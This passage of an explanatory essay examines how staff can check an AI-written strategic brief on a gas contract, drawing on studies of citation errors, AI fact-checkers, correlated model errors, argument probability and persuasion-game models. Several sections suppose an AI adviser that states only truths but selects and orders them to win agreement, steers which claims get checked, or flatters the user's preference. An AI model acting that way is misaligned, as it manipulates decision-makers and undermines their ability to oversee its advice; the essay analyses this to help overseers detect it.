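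Newer systems copy text very accurately but still misjudge what it means. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three tools the same 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. Schultz had already reviewed the articles by hand, so the team knew what was in them. Each tool had to supply a supporting quotation for every article. Codex gave 100 and Claude Code gave 101, all word for word. NotebookLM gave 101 but altered the wording of seven. The tools were less reliable at judging how fully an article discussed the plume. They classified between 40 and 79 per cent of the articles that only mentioned it as discussing it in depth. An AI that made the same mistake in the gas brief would present a diplomat's passing remark about the seller's mood as a report on the seller's intentions.

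An AI can also attribute a genuine quotation to the wrong source. When NotebookLM summarized the 102 articles, it credited one sentence to a published paper. Al Kalbani and colleagues found that the sentence came from a referee's comment on the paper's manuscript, not from its authors.

Numbers can be misattributed in the same way. In *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues examined research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. The agents' working files were public, so the researchers could look for each number's source. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or otherwise not results. The files supported 158 of the remaining 211. Of the 53 they did not support, 6 had no source at all, and 47 were real numbers attributed to the wrong thing, such as a result from the old method credited to the new one. One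 paper gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, when in the files it was the number of seconds a step had taken.

A checker should look at how the source calculated a figure, as well as whether the figure appears there. An official who looks only for "160" in the energy ministry's report will find it and move on, although the ministry may have calculated it for the coldest winter in thirty years.

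These errors often arise late in the process. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source research systems, in which some AI agents search and summarise while another assembles the report. Agents that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final report arose in the agent that assembled it. About 31 per cent of that agent's errors were statements its material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. These percentages are approximate because the tracing relied on an AI judge, which matched human labels on 76 per cent of a test sample. Staff should compare the finished brief with the original documents, because the brief may contain errors that the AI's notes do not.

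Researchers have measured much less about the last two steps of the procedure. None of the citation studies above checks whether an accurately reported fact is out of date or whether its source is credible. There is even less evidence from intelligence work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies. More than twenty listed invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. That study found a rate of 4 per cent, under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce.

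### How often the checkers are wrong

Checking 200 claims by hand takes more than a week, so staff will want software to do some of it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deliberately cautious checker that contains no language model. It looks for each of a paper's numbers in the result files, then tests whether the surrounding words match in both places. It also tries slightly altered versions of the number, and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them.

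On papers kept aside for testing, 27 of the 29 numbers the checker certified were correct, and across all the researchers' labelled data the figure was 78 of 85. Because the checker is this cautious, it certifies few claims. The researchers estimate that it certifies only about 23 per cent of them, after correcting for the many certified numbers they deliberately included in their sample. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so a missing certification means only that a person should check the number.

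At the same rates, which may not carry over to another kind of document, the checker would certify 46 of the 200 claims in the gas brief and be wrong about roughly 4 of those 46. An official would need more than 38 hours to check the remaining 154.

A language model given the same evidence was much less cautious, accepting nearly all the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place. Other tests of AI checkers show similar weaknesses. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 pairs of claims and sources, many with planted errors. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score that reaches 1 only if a checker passes every good citation and no bad ones. On whether the source supported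 the claim, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. Some models were more lenient than others, which the F1 score does not show.

A checker that is too lenient is more dangerous for a prime minister than one that is too strict, because its mistakes falsely reassure. In a small test in *InsightRAG* (2026), an AI judge and human readers disagreed about 4 of 24 citations, and the AI was more lenient in all four cases.

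People also miss errors, especially wrong conclusions drawn from correct facts. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (August 2026), Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues asked 22 people to check an article about films against the data behind it. The participants could use an automatic checker, question a chatbot, search the data or draw charts. The researchers had planted three true claims, two misleading ones and one that the data could not settle. Both the checker and the participants were nearly always right about the true claims. On the misleading claims, the checker's verdicts matched the researchers' in 12 of 29 cases, and the participants' verdicts did so in 15 of 29.

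Most of those misses concerned a single claim. Dramas did have the highest average rating, but the article concluded from this that audiences universally prefer serious stories. The gas brief contains a similar unsupported inference, from stalled talks to an even chance of escalation, and a checker who confirms that the talks stalled may accept the whole sentence. The result is only suggestive, because all 29 verdicts concerned only two claims, the automatic checker used the older model GPT-4.1, and participants could see the checker's answers before giving their own.

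| Checker | Correct claims it accepted | Faulty claims it failed to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere in the files (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Cautious checker (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
| Language model (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | about 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 |
| Automatic checker (Nguyen-Truong and colleagues) | 44 of 45 | 17 of 29 |
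| People with AI tools (Nguyen-Truong and colleagues) | 42 of 45 | 14 of 29 |

The human labels used as the standard in such studies are not perfect either. One of the people labelling numbers for Alfaqeeh and colleagues relabelled 20 of them without seeing the earlier answers. Five got a different label, in each case "wrong source", so the first labels had been too generous. A prime minister's staff should expect similar mistakes from a tired official who has already checked some 150 claims, and should allow for missed errors when deciding how many claims to draw at random for a spot-check.

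### When the checker shares the author's mistakes

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims are faulty and an AI checker misses 36 per cent of faulty claims, as the language model did with the research papers. About 7 errors get through. A second checker with the same miss rate but unrelated mistakes would cut that to 2 or 3. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, all 7 remain, and the prime minister has two reports that wrongly clear them.

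The same reasoning applies to the AI that wrote the brief. Two models that learned from the same text may both repeat an outdated figure for pipeline capacity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Checking the brief with another vendor's model therefore helps less than staff might hope.

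Shared sources can cause the same trouble without shared training. One of the summaries that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested described the Spanish plume as a layer of warm, moist air. In the original definition, the plume is warm and dry and lies above a moist layer, but several of the 102 articles contain this error. A checker who opened one of those articles would find the claim supported. Only someone who knew the subject, or checked the paper that first defined the term, would notice the mistake.

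It is easier to make two checks independent by changing the method than by changing the model. The study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested both methods on 129 numbers not used to tune either one, of which 35 were faulty. The language model wrongly accepted 11 and the cautious checker wrongly accepted 6. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted, only one was faulty. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about two, so the result fits independence, though the counts are small. The methods did share one weakness. The language model received only the three passages picked out by the other program's search, so it could not find the right passage if that search had missed it.

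Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, found a similar benefit when they compared AI judges that examined an argument one step at a time with judges that read it whole. Of the problems where at least one method failed, both failed on only 14 to 36 per cent. In arguments with planted errors, the step-by-step judges caught every invented citation, while the whole-argument judges caught 90 per cent.

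The most independent check on the gas brief is often also the easiest. For example, a phone call to the storage operator doesn't depend on the AI's training or its list of sources.

### What citations do to the reader's trust

Checking matters more because citations persuade people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this effect in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. Participants asked questions and received chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

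Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Looking at the sources may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted an answer were probably also more likely to open the citations. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations because participants chose whether to look.

Agreement between tools can also increase people's trust in an AI's answers. In the study by Nguyen-Truong and colleagues, 12 of the 22 participants said they trusted the AI more when its answers matched those of other tools and less when they differed. One participant was "mostly sure" of an answer once the automatic checker and the chatbot agreed, and completely sure after drawing a chart. The chart was a good reason for more confidence, and a better one than the agreement, because the checker and the chatbot both ran on GPT-4.1.

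A prime minister who sees 200 footnotes is therefore likely to trust the brief more before anyone has checked any of them. Footnotes are also awkward to check. Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest asking the AI for a table as well as the prose, with a quotation and a page number for each source, so that a simple script can confirm that every quotation is real. For the gas brief, staff could ask for one row per claim and spend their time checking whether the quotation supports the claim, how old it is, and who stood to gain from publishing it. A brief could pass all of these checks and still mislead if the AI had picked only the facts that favour signing.

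## How much do true premises raise the probability that the conclusion is right?

Suppose the prime minister's staff check every verifiable premise in the gas brief and find no errors. Their finding gives two reasons to put more trust in the advice to sign now. First, the premises support the conclusion, so confirming them makes it more probable. Second, an AI that gets 200 facts right is probably careful, and a careful adviser is more likely to be right about the things nobody could check. A leader can easily give both reasons too much weight.

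### When the conclusion follows from the premises

In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents this as a result by the philosopher Ernest Adams, which Suppes had first established in 1966. It holds because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is never more than the premises' separate chances of being false added together.

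If each of twenty premises has a probability of 0.98, their uncertainties add up to 0.40, so the conclusion is only guaranteed a probability of at least 0.60. That worst case arises when the argument needs every premise and no two premises are ever false together. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty premises are true is about 0.67. If the premises all come from one report and are either all true or all false, it is 0.98. Staff who know only the individual probabilities can't tell which figure applies. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine treat independence as an assumption about the world that logic alone can't justify.

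The guaranteed minimum probability of the conclusion falls quickly as an argument gets longer. If each premise has an uncertainty of 0.02, the minimum reaches zero at 50 premises, and the gas brief has 200 factual claims. In *Degradation in Probability Logic*, Wallmann and Kleiter study a related problem, in which extra premises make the probability of a conclusion less precise.

A long argument can still be reliable if some of its premises are redundant. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. It seems reasonable to conclude that at least 600 are, since that would still be true if a couple of dozen answers were wrong. Concluding that exactly 629 are would be rash, because a single wrong answer could make that false. Adams's refined version of the bound therefore gives less weight to premises that have a substitute. If a conclusion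 depends on a contract being binding and at least one of two pipelines being open, each pipeline claim gets half weight. With an uncertainty of 0.1 for each of the three claims, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.2 instead of 0.3.

The last step of the gas brief can be written as a valid argument. Signing is the better choice if the three cost figures are right, escalation is likely enough, escalation is likely enough to cause a cut, no third option is better, and the government should choose the lowest expected cost. Suppose the premise that escalation is likely enough has a probability of 0.7 and the other six premises each have 0.98. The conclusion then has a probability of at least 0.58. If staff could make the other six certain, this minimum would rise only to 0.70, because the doubt about escalation would remain.

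### When the premises only support the conclusion

Much of the reasoning in a strategic brief, such as the step from stalled talks to likely escalation, is not deductive. Let C be the statement that signing is the better choice, given everything a well-informed analyst could find out, and let A be the statement that all the brief's premises are true. The probability of C is then:

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

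Suppose the prime minister initially puts the probability that all the premises are true at 0.7. If they are, the advice to sign has a 0.8 chance of being right. If at least one is false, it has a 0.4 chance, because a faulty argument sometimes reaches the right conclusion. The probability that signing is the better choice is therefore (0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.68.

If staff verify every premise, P(A) becomes 1 and the probability of the conclusion rises to 0.80. More checking of the same premises cannot raise it further, because the remaining doubt of 0.20 concerns the inference from the premises to the conclusion, which nobody has checked.

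The gain of 0.12 is the chance that some premise was false (0.3) multiplied by the difference that a false premise makes (0.8 minus 0.4). So verification adds little when the premises were already credible, and nothing when the conclusion would be just as probable if some were false. Confirming 200 well-known statistics, for example, may barely raise the probability that the conclusion is right.

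Even the 0.80 assumes that staff can check every premise and never make a mistake. Suppose they can verify only the facts and source descriptions. If there is a 0.875 chance that these are all true and an independent 0.8 chance that the estimates and assumptions are all true, the two multiply to the original 0.7. Verifying the facts and source descriptions then raises P(A) to 0.8 and the conclusion's probability from 0.68 to only 0.72. If staff instead check everything but would overlook a false premise one time in three, a clean result raises P(A) to 0.875 and the conclusion's probability to 0.75.

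Checks also go out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field, but the record of the successful check stays in the agent's context. The check was sound, but it doesn't cover the new draft. If the AI revises the gas brief after the staff have finished checking it, they need to check whatever the revision affects.

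The 0.8 for P(C|A) is an estimate, and it matters more than any single fact in the brief. If the true figure is 0.6, verifying every premise raises the conclusion's probability from 0.54 to 0.60. The prime minister can't get the figure from the AI without relying on the judgment that is in doubt.

### True premises and missing ones

The premises of a valid argument guarantee its conclusion whatever else we learn, but in any other argument, new information can weaken or remove the support the premises give. Suppose the country that pipes the seller's gas has signed a binding agreement to keep it flowing for two years, whatever happens in the dispute. The talks have still stalled and all 200 factual claims are still true, but a cut is now much less likely. Philosophers call a fact like this a defeater. Under what they call the requirement of total evidence, people should judge a conclusion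 by all the relevant evidence they have, including any defeaters.

P(C|A) should already allow for defeaters, such as a decisive fact that the brief leaves out. If the chance of such an omission is one in five, and the advice has a 0.95 chance of being right without one and a 0.2 chance with one, P(C|A) is 0.80. Checking the stated premises does not change the chance of an omission, but searching for omissions could. If the AI picks its facts to suit its advice, an omission is more likely and P(C|A) is lower. With a one-in-two chance of an omission, it would be 0.575.

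### Can anyone calculate confidence in a whole argument?

Safety engineers face a similar problem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a railway or an oil platform is safe enough to operate. The person who approves it wants to know how confident to be in that conclusion, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed ways to calculate this from confidence in each part of the argument.

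Graydon and Holloway (2016), in the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such techniques and found counterexamples for nine. In several of the counterexamples, plentiful good evidence hid a serious gap. One concerned a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence for all of them was good, the technique gave the safety claim a score of 0.801 out of 1. When they made the evidence on one hazard very bad, the score fell only to 0.765. When they then relabelled 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079.

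Another of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples is closer to the gas brief's unstated claim that nothing important is missing. In it, an argument concluded that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list was complete from 85 per cent to 0.1 per cent, confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 89 per cent to 86 per cent. They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide which critical systems to operate until strong evidence shows that the results are trustworthy.

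The simplest formulas err in the opposite direction and give very low figures. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied two of them to part of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out cyberattacks. One adds up the doubts, as in Adams's bound, and the other multiplies the probabilities. The part had only seven components, but 95 per cent confidence in its overall claim required 99.3 per cent confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that level where the components involve judgments about the future. They still found the exercise useful, because estimating the figures can expose weak points and improve the argument.

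*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) replies to Graydon and Holloway. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier proposed both formulas that Barrett and colleagues used, but they no longer recommend them for general use because the results are always very low and barely reflect how the argument works. Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of support. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence in a claim and an independent analysis gives 90 per cent, the chance that both have missed a problem is 0.05 × 0.10, so the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. They then multiply this by their confidence that the two methods are independent and sufficient. If that is 90 per cent, the total falls to about 89.5 per cent, which is less than the 95 per cent that testing alone seemed to provide.

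The same multiplication deals with the incomplete hazard list. Confidence in safety can't exceed confidence that the list is complete, so it is close to zero if the list is almost certainly incomplete. Where the claim about one hazard is weak and the rest are strong, Bloomfield and Rushby say that reviewers using their method would reject the argument before calculating anything, because they must first search for defeaters and judge whether the argument is logically sound.

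This answers the counterexamples, but it leaves most of the work to the reviewers. An engineering firm has people who can judge whether an argument is sound, while the prime minister turned to an AI partly for lack of such people. Bloomfield and Rushby also defend their method with reasoning and worked examples but don't report the kind of trial that Graydon and Holloway asked for. The prime minister can safely borrow one rule from them, which is to treat completeness and the strength of the inference as limits on the total and not average them in with 200 accurate facts.

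Refusing to use numbers can also cause problems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. But they also note that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

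### What a clean check shows about the adviser

Checks also provide evidence about the AI itself. Suppose the prime minister thinks the AI could be one of three kinds of adviser. A careful adviser tries to get everything right. A careless one makes many factual errors. A persuader states only truths but arranges them to win agreement. Staff check a batch of claims and pass the brief if they find no significant error. The table gives the prime minister's probability for each kind before and after the check. The updated probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the chance that this kind of adviser would produce the observed result, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

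| Adviser | Before the check | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure | After many passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Careless | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.84 | Almost 0 |
| Persuader | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

A pass halves the probability that the adviser is careless, but slightly raises the probability that it is a persuader. A careful adviser and a persuader are equally likely to pass, so the odds between them stay at six to one however many batches the staff check. The final column assumes that each batch is an independent test.

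Suppose a careful adviser's recommendation on the contract has a 0.8 probability of being right, and the other two advisers' recommendations each have a 0.5 probability. Before any checks, the advice has a 0.68 probability of being right. One passed check raises this to 0.72, and further passes can't raise it above 0.76. One failed check lowers it from 0.68 to 0.54. The prime minister therefore learns more from a failed check than from a passed one, so checks are worth running even if a pass adds little confidence.

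The prime minister should not add this gain to the 0.12 calculated earlier. Both come from the same check, and the 0.8 used there for P(C|A) already depends on what kind of adviser chose the premises and drew the inference.

### When accuracy on facts carries over to judgment

The calculation assumes that an adviser who is careful with facts also weighs them well. That is often reasonable for people, because a civil servant who checks every date probably also thinks hard about the conclusion. It is less safe for an AI, since the tools Al Kalbani and colleagues tested could copy quotations almost perfectly and still misjudge how fully an article discussed its subject. Accuracy on checkable claims is good evidence of sound judgment only if both come from the same abilities and habits.

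The AI must also take as much care over claims that nobody can check. A developer might reward a model during training for accurate citations, because those are easy to score, but have no way to reward good strategic judgment. Each new version would then get more facts right without giving better advice. Staff who saw the error rate fall would trust the advice more without good reason.

The adviser's incentives also matter. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Only 5 per cent of the studies sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those sponsored by non-profits. Companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of their most promising drugs, so the gap does not prove bias. But a reader who confirmed every figure in one of the studies would still have reason to ask who paid for it. The prime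 minister should likewise ask whether the AI's developer, or whoever wrote its instructions, gains if the government signs.

Researchers could test whether the AI systems that get the most facts right also give the best advice by asking many systems about the same decisions and scoring the facts and the advice separately. They would need to use new decisions, because the systems may have read how past ones turned out.

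### Can a non-expert judge an expert?

Philosophers have long debated whether it is rational to trust an expert whose reasons one cannot assess, and Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is. A person can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without having or even understanding the expert's reasons. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had reached a given number in it. If nobody could rationally rely on others' work, such a paper could not give anyone knowledge.

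Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson should usually defer to experts, because a layperson's questions expose only the most obvious frauds and only another expert can tell whether an objection is good. An important exception is when there is evidence that the expert is biased or acting in bad faith. This evidence matters more to a layperson than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the argument themselves. The prime minister also can't test the AI's synthesis, and therefore has to care about the AI's incentives.

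Hardwig accepts two objections to this view. A layperson who can't rank disagreeing experts has no rational way to choose between them, and even a careful layperson may defer to a fraud. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects Hardwig's claim that people who rely on experts have no evidence for what they believe. Almassi argues that dropping this claim avoids the paradoxes in Hardwig's position and preserves the importance of relying on experts. The three-adviser example fits Almassi's view, since a passed check raises the probability that the advice is right and is therefore some evidence for it, even though the check provides no information about gas.

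Hardwig's argument is also harder to apply to an AI. It works only if there is good reason to believe that the adviser has carried out the necessary inquiry, and if the chain of people relying on one another ends with someone who has the evidence. Staff can trace a citation in the brief back to the storage operator, but they can't trace the escalation estimate of 0.5 to its evidence if nobody knows how the AI reached it.

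Goldman thinks laypeople can do more than defer to experts, and distinguishes two ways an expert's argument can justify belief. With direct justification, the listener accepts the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. With indirect justification, the listener infers from how the expert argues that the expert probably knows the subject, for example because the expert answers every objection while a rival may answer none. Goldman warns that direct justification is difficult for novices, because they usually can't assess how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A prime minister who has verified every premise in the gas brief still has this problem.

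Indirect justification has its own weakness, since a quick and polished reply may show only that the speaker is good at debating. Fluency is even weaker evidence when the speaker is a language model, because language models are fluent on almost any subject.

Goldman lists four other kinds of evidence: agreement from other experts, their ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past success. Agreement counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's thousand followers add no evidence, because they would repeat what the guru says whether or not it was right. Agreement from a second AI that shares the first one's mistakes adds no evidence for the same reason.

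Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer real expertise without sharing it. Goldman admits that novices often cannot get such a track record, and the prime minister has none for ten-year gas contracts.

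Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* examines the hardest cases, fields where it takes an expert to recognise an expert. Such a "cognitive island" has no test that an outsider can apply, and no link to another field that has one. Morality and aesthetics may be islands, but medicine is not one if outsiders can see that patients recover.

The gas brief is only partly on an island, because anyone can check the storage figures, but no outsider can test before the deadline whether the AI has weighed the risks well. Checking the figures helps outsiders assess that weighing only if skill with facts is linked to skill at weighing them, so Nguyen's second condition raises the same question as the three-adviser example.

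Nguyen warns that people on an island who have poor judgment may choose bad experts, whose advice then makes their judgment worse. A prime minister who tries several AI systems and keeps the one whose advice seems most sensible could do this without noticing, even if every fact in that system's briefs is correct.

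## What if the adviser picks only the facts that favour its advice?

An adviser that states only truths passes every fact-check, even if it picks them to win agreement. How strongly its facts support its advice depends on how it picked them. Suppose ten indicators bear on the gas decision, such as the tone of the talks and the state of the seller's pipelines. Each favours signing with probability 0.6 if signing is the better choice and 0.4 if it is not, independently of the others. The AI's brief reports four indicators that favour signing, and staff confirm all four.

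If the AI drew those four at random, each one multiplies the odds that signing is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and together they multiply the odds by about 5.1. A prime minister who started at even odds should then put the probability that signing is right at 84 per cent.

But perhaps the AI looked at all ten indicators and would have reported four favourable ones whenever it found at least four. The reader then learns only that at least four of the ten favour signing. The chance of that is about 0.95 if signing is right and 0.62 if it is wrong, so the odds that signing is right rise by a factor of only about 1.5, and the probability rises to 60 per cent.

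The factor shrinks as the AI has more facts to choose from. With thirty indicators, it would find four favourable ones almost every time even if signing were wrong, so the prime minister would learn practically nothing from the four true facts. An AI that has read thousands of pages may have far more than thirty to choose from.

An AI can filter the facts this way without intending to mislead. It may settle on an answer early and then look for support, or its search tool may return mostly articles in favour of the contract.

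### When silence is informative

Now suppose the prime minister knows that there are ten indicators and that the AI reports every favourable one. If it reports four, the other six must be unfavourable. The probability that signing is right falls from 50 to 31 per cent, even though every fact in the brief supports signing.

The economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman published models of this kind of inference in 1981. In their models, a sender can prove any true statement about its private information, and the receiver knows what the sender could have proved. The sender typically ends up revealing everything, as Burdea, Montero and Sefton explain in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2020). For example, gas sellers might each be able to prove how reliable they are on a scale from 1 to 10. The best seller publishes its score. Buyers infer that any silent seller scores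 9 or less, so a seller with a 9 gains by publishing too. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the same reasoning applies to each lower score in turn, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from publishing.

Unravelling can fail if the receiver does not know how many facts the sender has, because the sender may be silent only because it has nothing more to report. It can also fail if the sender can show only part of what it knows, since even a sender with excellent evidence then has to leave some out. Both problems affect the gas brief, because nobody has a list of everything the AI came across and the brief is meant to be short.

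### Checking one claim out of two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, ask what a listener should do when they have time to check only one of two claims. One of their examples is a consultant who wants a project to go ahead whatever the facts. In their main numerical case, a proposal has two aspects, each with a score between 0 and 1, and all scores are equally likely. The listener should accept the proposal if the scores add up to at least 1. The speaker knows both scores, always wants the proposal accepted and can claim anything.

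A listener who ignores the speaker, checks one of the two scores and accepts if it is at least 1/2 decides wrongly a quarter of the time. Letting the speaker choose which score to show doesn't reduce errors if the threshold stays at 1/2, because the speaker then needs only one decent score. The best rule lets the speaker choose but accepts only a score of at least 2/3, to compensate for the speaker's freedom to hide the weaker one. This cuts the error rate to one sixth.

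For the gas contract, the two aspects might be the risk of a supply cut and the strength of the seller's obligation to deliver. If staff can examine only one and the AI steers them towards the obligation, they should accept the advice only if the obligation is very strong, because the AI may have steered them away from a weak case on the risk.

In other situations, the listener should choose at random which statement to check, so that the speaker can't predict it. Suppose the listener should accept a proposal only if at least two of three statements are true, and each is as likely to be true as false. The listener asks the speaker to name two true statements and checks one of them at random. A speaker with only one true statement has to lie about the other and is caught half the time, so the listener is wrong in 3 cases out of 16. Without the random choice, any rule is wrong in at least 4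 cases out of 16.

Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that, when a proposal has two aspects, a listener who uses the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If good proposals are rare, the listener can reject every proposal. If they are common, the listener can ask for a full description and check one aspect at random. An adviser has to lie about at least one aspect to make a bad proposal look good, so the check catches the lie at least half the time, while a good proposal described honestly always passes.

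In a later paper, *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) consider a speaker who chooses which evidence to present. In their example, the speaker knows how ten people will vote and mentions three who support candidate A. This suggests that A is ahead if it comes from a friend, but it is weak evidence if the speaker is trying to persuade the listener that A will win.

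The listener can respond by being strict about which facts count. Suppose there are five facts, each as likely as not to favour the speaker. The listener should agree if at least three do, but the speaker can show only two. A listener who accepts any two favourable facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases. A listener who accepts two favourable facts only if they are next to each other on a numbered list is wrong in 5. This rule works even though the numbering is unrelated to the facts' content, because a speaker with three favourable facts has a neighbouring pair in nine cases out of ten, while a speaker with only two has one in four cases out of ten.

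### When one random check reveals everything

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, found that a single random check can sometimes reveal everything the sender knows. In their example, a firm hiring a programmer wants to know how good a candidate is at maths and at coding, but it can give only one test. The candidate wants the firm to believe that the sum of the two skills is as high as possible. The firm lets the candidate set the probability of each test and treats those probabilities as a claim about the ratio between the skills.

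Suppose the true scores are 0.6 for maths and 0.3 for coding. An honest candidate asks the firm to pick the test at random, with probability 2/3 for maths and 1/3 for coding. Whichever test the firm gives, it can calculate the other score from the 2:1 ratio and reach the correct total of 0.9. A candidate who pretends to be equally good at both asks for even odds. The firm then believes the total is 1.2 after a maths test and 0.6 after a coding test. The average is still 0.9, so the candidate gains nothing by lying.

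Whether such a scheme exists depends on what the sender gains from each good impression. One exists if the qualities are substitutes, meaning that a good impression on one makes a good impression on the other less valuable to the sender (a "submodular" payoff). One also exists in the borderline case, as in the example, where the gains simply add up.

No such scheme exists if the qualities are strict complements (strictly supermodular), meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. Suppose the firm values a programmer according to the weaker of two skills, maths and coding. Someone with only one of these skills will claim both unless the firm is certain to test the missing one. To deter both kinds of programmer, the firm would have to be certain to test both skills, but it can run only one test.

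The case for signing looks more like this second kind. It needs both a serious risk of a cut and a seller who will keep delivering, and either fact alone does little to help an AI that wants the prime minister to sign. In that case, no randomising scheme lets staff learn both facts from one check.

### How an adviser can steer the check

The listener in these two papers can announce a rule for checking and stick to it. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025; revised March 2026) drops that assumption. A seller knows which attributes of a product are good and always wants a sale. The buyer can check one attribute before deciding. The paper identifies a family of equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. In these equilibria, the seller names the best few attributes without saying whether they are good, and the buyer checks one of them at random and buys only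 if it is good.

In their numerical example, a product has four attributes, and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. A buyer who checks one attribute at random finds it good 50 per cent of the time. That rises to 60 per cent if the buyer checks one of the best three, as named by the seller, 70 per cent for one of the best two and 80 per cent for the single best. A buyer who checks the single best attribute and finds it good should expect 2.5 good attributes in total if they know how the seller chose it, but will expect 3 if they think it was chosen at random.

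The seller's steering does not leave an alert buyer worse off than a random check would. But the higher the price, the longer the seller's list of suggestions must be for the buyer to follow it. If each good attribute is worth 1 to the buyer, the buyer will follow a suggestion of one attribute up to a price of about 1.67 and a list of three up to about 2.33. Above those prices, the buyer would do better to check something the seller left out. A ten-year gas contract is expensive, so staff who have checked only what the AI suggested should also check something it did not mention.

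### What the models assume about the adviser

| Model | What the adviser wants | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Grossman | To look as good as possible | The reader knows what the adviser could have proved |
| Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004 | A yes, whatever the truth | The reader knows how common good and bad proposals are |
| Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006 | A yes, whatever the truth | The reader knows which facts the adviser could show in each situation |
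| Carroll and Egorov | The best possible overall impression | The reader knows how the adviser's reward depends on that impression |
| Ball and Gao | A yes, whatever the truth | Each side correctly anticipates the other, and all attributes look alike beforehand |

It is unclear whether an AI adviser has any such aim. If someone has instructed it to promote the contract, the models that assume it always favours a yes fit well. If its training rewarded approval from users, it may instead aim to please the prime minister, and so pick facts that support whatever the prime minister already prefers. The models could then apply only if staff knew which answer the AI was trying to support.

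The AI may also not favour any outcome for the contract, and may present one-sided facts only because its search results were one-sided. A stricter standard of evidence still helps in that case, because it corrects for selection whatever the cause. Carroll and Egorov's scheme would not help, because it requires a sender who knows the truth and responds to incentives.

### A laboratory test

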